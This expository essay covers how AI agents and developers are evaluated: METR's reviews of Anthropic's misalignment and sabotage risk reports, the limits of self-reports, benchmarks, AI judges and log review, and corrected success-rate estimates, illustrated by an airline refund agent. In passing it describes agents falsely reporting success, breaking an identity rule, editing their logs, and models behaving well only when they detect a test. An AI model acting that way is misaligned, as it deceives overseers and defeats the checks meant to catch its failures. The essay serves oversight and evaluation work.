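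In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic's conclusion was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

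How long a conclusion about a system's safety remains true depends on the reasons for it. Limited capability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, whereas good safeguards might also contain that model. For example, an airline could truthfully report that its agent had never given a refund to a thief, but if the agent could not yet issue refunds, that record would be no reason to let it start.

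METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains examples that the public version leaves out. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version could have ended up too confident in that monitoring.

### What an outside reviewer needs

That review was, in METR's words, "relatively lightweight", because it relied solely on the internal report. METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning and notice missing evidence, but it couldn't search for incidents that Anthropic had overlooked. METR had used other kinds of access in earlier reviews. It received written answers and interviewed staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and it put more than two dozen questions to the company for a review in March 2026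 (METR, 2026).

Since October 2026, six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as the company's own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

Deeper access can change a verdict. On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different part of the same risk report, on the danger of AI systems automating AI research. This time METR had the private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

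These cases suggest what a reviewer should ask for:

- complete records, including failed and uncertain cases, from which she can draw her own sample
- the instructions and measured error rates of any classifier behind the headline figures
- conversations with the staff who did the work, since they may know about problems that nobody wrote down
- the right to publish her verdict and to disclose whether the company removed anything important.

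Checking a single number may take less work than this list implies. A reviewer could estimate the unaided success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks to within about 5 percentage points by labeling a random sample of 400. At 15 minutes a task, that would take 100 hours. She would have to label the tasks before seeing the classifier's outputs, or automation bias could lead her to repeat its mistakes.

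Outside scrutiny can help before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering material to share with METR, the company came across the transcripts that its first search for break-ins had missed.

### Confidentiality, dependence and cost

A reviewer with more access usually sees more secrets that she can't publish. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's lightweight review, although it had the right to redact or veto it. But Anthropic did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addressed much the same question about Anthropic that OpenAI had answered about itself. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations,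 so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from it.

METR partly made up for the redactions by publishing its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR on how the hidden evidence supports those conclusions, but they know which parts they are taking on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment that involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a similar statement on redactions.

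Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to serve as a meaningful check on the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

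METR's later reviews weaken the complaint about independence but not the one about authority. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to call its host's report "far from adequate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. METR can criticise a decision in public but can't stop it, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may also soften her criticism without noticing.

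Six people each reading one transcript a minute, full time, would need about 13 years to read the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed in Anthropic's wider search for break-ins. An outside team with so few staff therefore has to rely partly on the company's models or use its own search tools.

### Current commitments and rules

Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the Trump administration in December 2026:

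| Due | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum company standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance |

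The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The dated commitments also don't specify which records the auditors will see or what they may publish, and METR's experience suggests that an audit's value depends heavily on both.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, but not to use outside evaluators. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 commits its signatories to independent external evaluation, with exceptions. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply by disclosing that it involved none.

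## Comparing and combining the methods

An auditor checking a developer and an airline checking its refund agent use the same kinds of evidence, and each kind reveals only some failures. Researchers seldom combine them. Of the 84 papers that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reviewed, only 15% used both technical and human-centred measures.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it sees | What it misses | How it can be gamed | Cost | When it is enough alone |
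|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What the agent claims | False successes, omitted gaps | Training that rewards convincing reports | Almost none | The agent admits failure |
| Benchmark | End state on fixed tasks | Conditions nobody wrote into the check | Memorised answers, shortcuts | High to build, low to run | A program can check the whole objective, as with a proof |
| User feedback | Whether users think they got what they wanted | Broken rules, late failures | Flattery, polished presentation | Low, more with follow-up | Users see the result at once |
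| AI judge | Whatever evidence it receives | Facts outside that evidence | Confident wording | Seconds per run, plus human labels to test it | The question is narrow, the record answers it, and the judge has done well against human labels |
| Log review | Each recorded step | Effects outside the log | An agent that can edit its log | Minutes to many hours per log | The question is whether a step took place |
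| Effect review | Changes beyond the task | Rare, late or unrecorded changes | A flattering baseline, omitted runs | Copies of records, months of follow-up | The question is whether a particular harm occurred |

The last column covers less than it appears to. For example, an airline can trust an agent's admission that it failed, but it can't use admissions to estimate how often the agent fails, because agents admit only some of their failures.

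### The four endings under each check

The table below shows the result of each check for the four versions of the airline example, assuming the check works as intended. In all four versions, the agent cancels Friday's flight.

| Check | Honest success | False success | Admitted failure | Corrupt success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Success | Success | Failure | Success |
| Benchmark-style check of the records | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
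| Customer's rating at the end of the chat | Happy | Happy | Unhappy | Happy |
| Customer's answer a month later | Paid | Not paid | Not paid | Paid |
| AI judge with the closing message | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AI judge with the log, policy and ledger | Pass | Fail, false claim | Fail, honest | Refund made, rule broken |
| Log review without the ledger | Rules followed | Caught if the log shows the payment failing | Failure reported | Rule broken |
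| Effect review | Flight gone, refund made | Flight gone, no refund | Flight gone, no refund | Flight gone, refund made |

Only the judge with the log, policy and ledger can distinguish all four endings by itself, and real judges make mistakes. Three facts together also distinguish them: whether the agent claimed success, whether the ledger contains the refund, and whether a matching identity lookup came before the refund. Programs can collect all three for every request. The airline should record them separately, because averaging them into one score would hide the difference between a false claim and a skipped identity check.

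The labor-intensive methods are for faults that nobody has listed. Suppose in a fifth version the agent also cancels the return flight. All three facts would look the same as in the honest success, but an effect review would find the second cancellation.

### Why a second check may add little

Suppose an AI judge misses 20% of failed refunds and a human reviewer working alone also misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same failure in 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, of cases. Now suppose the reviewer sees the judge's verdict and accepts it without checking half the time. When the judge misses a failure, she accepts the wrong verdict in half of the cases and misses the failure herself in 20% of the rest. Together they then miss 0.20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20), or 12%, of failed refunds.

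| Relation between the two checks | Failures that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4% |
| No contact, but the same failures are hard for both | 6% |
| Reviewer defers half the time | 12% |
| Reviewer always defers | 20% |

The 6% figure is based on the assumption that easy and hard failures are equally common, and that each check misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Hiding the judge's verdict from the reviewer therefore helps a lot but doesn't make their errors independent.

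The airline has to count the failures that both checks miss. Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem, since the reviewer misses 20% in every row. If the airline plants 50 known failures and each check misses 10, independent errors would produce about 2 shared misses. Six or more would suggest that the second check adds much less than it seems to.

Checks tend to share errors when they rely on the same evidence. One confident sentence from the agent can mislead both a customer rating the chat at its end and a judge that reads only the closing message. Either check is better combined with the payment ledger, which the agent's wording doesn't affect. Running the same model several times is a poor substitute for different evidence. Mohammadi found that a majority of three verdicts did no better than a single verdict.

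Tests before release can also share a weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If an agent follows the identity policy only when it detects a test, it could score well on ten benchmarks and still break the policy in real use. Logs from ordinary work would be more likely to reveal the violations.

A second check also raises more false alarms. Suppose 900 of 1,000 refunds succeed, and the judge and the reviewer each wrongly flag 5% of the successful ones. The judge alone catches 80 of the 100 failures and raises 45 false alarms. If their errors are independent, accepting a flag from either one catches 96 failures but raises about 88 false alarms. The 16 extra catches may be worth the 43 extra false alarms if a missed failure costs a customer her fare, but perhaps not if it only delays a seat change.

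### Correcting a cheap measure with a costly one

The checks described so far are meant to find individual failures. To estimate a success rate, an evaluator can use an easy-to-collect measure on every run and correct it with expert verdicts on a few. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the trade-off between a small set of human labels, which gives an estimate with a wide margin of error, and a large set of AI verdicts, which gives a biased one.

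Prediction-powered inference combines the two. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all runs + (experts' rate − judge's rate) on the reviewed runs

Suppose an AI judge passes 82% of 10,000 runs. Experts review a random 400 of them:

| | Experts passed | Experts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 284 | 44 |
| Judge failed | 8 | 64 |

In 11% of the reviewed runs, the judge passed work that the experts failed, and in 2% it failed work that they passed. Its pass rate on those runs was therefore 9 points too high, so the corrected rate is 82 − 9, or 73%.

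In this sample the experts' own pass rate is also 73%, but the correction is still useful because it removes some of the effect of chance in which runs are sampled. If the 400 runs had happened to include more easy ones, the judge might have passed 85% of them and the experts 76%. The corrected rate would still be 73%.

The margin of error depends mainly on how much the gap between judge and experts varies from run to run. That gap is −1 in 11% of runs, +1 in 2% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.13 − 0.09², or about 0.122. The variance of the judge's own verdicts is 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.148. The 95% margin is

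1.96 × √(0.122 ÷ 400 + 0.148 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 3.5 points

With the experts' 400 verdicts alone, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 400), or about 4.4 points. To reduce it to 3.5 points without the judge, the experts would have to review about 617 runs. At ten minutes a run, using the judge saves them about 36 hours.

The judge's uncorrected 82% has a margin of only 0.8 points, which makes it look like the most precise figure. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns researchers never to run statistical tests on raw judge scores. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" with human raters produced a highly significant but false finding, even though the researchers in the scenario had combined several judges and validated them on separate data. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding in Arawjo's simulations was highest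 when agreement was "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that a judge with little random error but a small consistent bias gives a narrow margin around the wrong number.

The method also needs a reasonably good judge. Arawjo suggests using one only if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least about 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the example agrees with the experts on 87% of runs, but its squared correlation is only 0.43. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred in 68% of 39,716 comparisons. That is a squared correlation of about 0.13 if people and the model each chose the first and second answers about equally often. Arawjo's software also does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

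The correction assumes that the 400 runs are a random sample of the 10,000, so they can't include logs that someone picked because they looked suspicious. It also assumes that the judge is the same model with the same instructions throughout, and that nobody used the 400 verdicts to improve those instructions. If the airline updates its agent, it needs a new sample, because the judge may score the new version more leniently.

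The method also relies on the experts being right. If they wrongly pass 5 runs in every 100 and make no other mistakes, the true success rate is 68%, outside the interval of 69.5% to 76.5%. The estimate would also be off if the experts saw the judge's verdict first and accepted it half the time. The measured gap would halve to 4.5 points, and the corrected rate would be 77.5%. The earlier correction for an imperfect grader has the same weakness, because it also relies on someone's verdicts to measure the grader's errors.

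### Stakes, reversibility and visibility

Reviewing a particular run is worth the cost if

chance it failed × chance the review catches it × loss the review would prevent > cost of the review

Suppose it costs the airline $4 to review a refund, reviewers catch 80% of faults, and catching one in time saves $150. If 2% of ordinary refunds are faulty, reviewing one saves $2.40 on average, which is less than the review costs. If 20% of the refunds that a program flags are faulty, reviewing one of those saves $24 on average. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary refunds is still worthwhile, because the airline can check whether the 2% is correct and may find faults that the program doesn't look for.

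A review after the fact prevents less loss when the agent's action is hard to reverse. Once a thief has withdrawn a refund, reviewing the log won't recover the money, so someone has to check before the agent acts. The airline can rely more on customers to report failures when they can easily see whether the agent succeeded.

| Agent's task | Stakes, reversibility and visibility | Sensible minimum |
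|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for staff to send | Low stakes, easy to undo, staff see the result | Track how much staff rewrite |
| Move a customer to another seat | Low stakes, usually easy to undo, customer can see it | Check the booking record, count complaints |
| Refund $150 | Moderate stakes, hard to undo, visible after some days | Check every ledger entry and identity lookup, sample logs, ask customers later |
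| Refund $5,000 to a new account | High stakes, hard to undo, real passenger may not notice | All of the above, plus a person's approval beforehand |

For the ordinary refunds, the whole procedure could go like this:

1. Before the agent starts, write down what counts as success and which effects are forbidden. Friday's booking must be cancelled, the fare must reach the right account, and a matching identity lookup must come first. The agent must not change other bookings or write to anyone except the customer.
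2. After every run, have a program check the end state and the identity lookup, and compare the result with the agent's claim.
3. Review a random sample of logs to estimate how often the agent fails, and a separate set of suspicious ones to find faults. Reviewers should reach their own verdict before they see the agent's or the judge's.
4. Ask a random sample of customers whether the money arrived, once it should have.
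5. Some weeks later, look for effects outside the task, such as disputed payments, repeat calls and passengers whose return flights have disappeared.

When a review reveals a new kind of fault, the airline should add it to the written criteria and, if possible, to the program. If it changes the criteria for runs it has already scored, it should rescore all of them, or its success rates before and after the change won't be comparable.

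### Official guidance

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 supports most of these steps, although much of it is still in draft. For example, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells outside evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. The document is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

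The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also starts with objectives. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting the results. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also from NIST, presents a draft four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The method calls for evidence that a system meets those goals "while minimizing negative impacts", which fits the advice to list forbidden effects along with the criteria for success.

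Both bodies treat automatic scoring as only part of the evidence. NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective but are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The international network recommends them as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. It warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards measuring what a machine can score. It also wants evaluators to check AI judges against human verdicts on a representative sample, and names prediction-powered inference as one way to improve reliability. It also proposes using several judges and measuring how far they agree, but Arawjo's demonstration suggests that neither can replace using human verdicts to correct the judges' scores.

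The network advises evaluators to keep complete records of both the agent's work and the judge's, and to read transcripts, especially of failed or unusual runs. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had too many transcripts to read by hand when it searched its own evaluations for cheating, so it gave AI reviewers a rubric of known risks. CAISI later contributed to the guide by Dubois and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute. The guide recommends sampling logs both at random and strategically, and reading extra logs from any rare but important category. An airline that reads extra logs of large refunds has to weight them by their real share of all logs before it reports an overall success rate.

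Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. It asks NIST to expand its guidance so that evaluators measure consistency, robustness to small changes, whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail, and how severe its failures are. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. In the tau-bench customer-service tests, the most common violations for every model were incorrect charges or refunds. The researchers found these by analysing transcripts and could not have seen them in the final scores.

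The guidance is least settled on what to do after release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations need to monitor systems in use because tests before release can't account for real conditions. One of their reasons for monitoring is to find unexpected consequences, which is also the purpose of the last step in the airline's procedure. But they describe best practices as "nascent", and their open questions include how often to monitor and how to balance automated with human-validated monitoring. NIST is also trying out ways to combine evidence. Its ARIA programme puts expert annotations and testers' feedback into a tree of measures, so that evaluators can look at the parts behind an overall result, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How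 AI Is Evaluated*.

An airline with a small budget will find little official advice on where to start. The international network doesn't cover tests of agents in its document, although it notes that many of the same practices apply, and it calls what evaluators with few resources should do first an open question. A sensible start would be to use programs to check the ledger and the identity lookup for every refund, then review a random sample of logs. The programs cost little to run and distinguish the four endings, and the sample might reveal faults the airline didn't know to look for.
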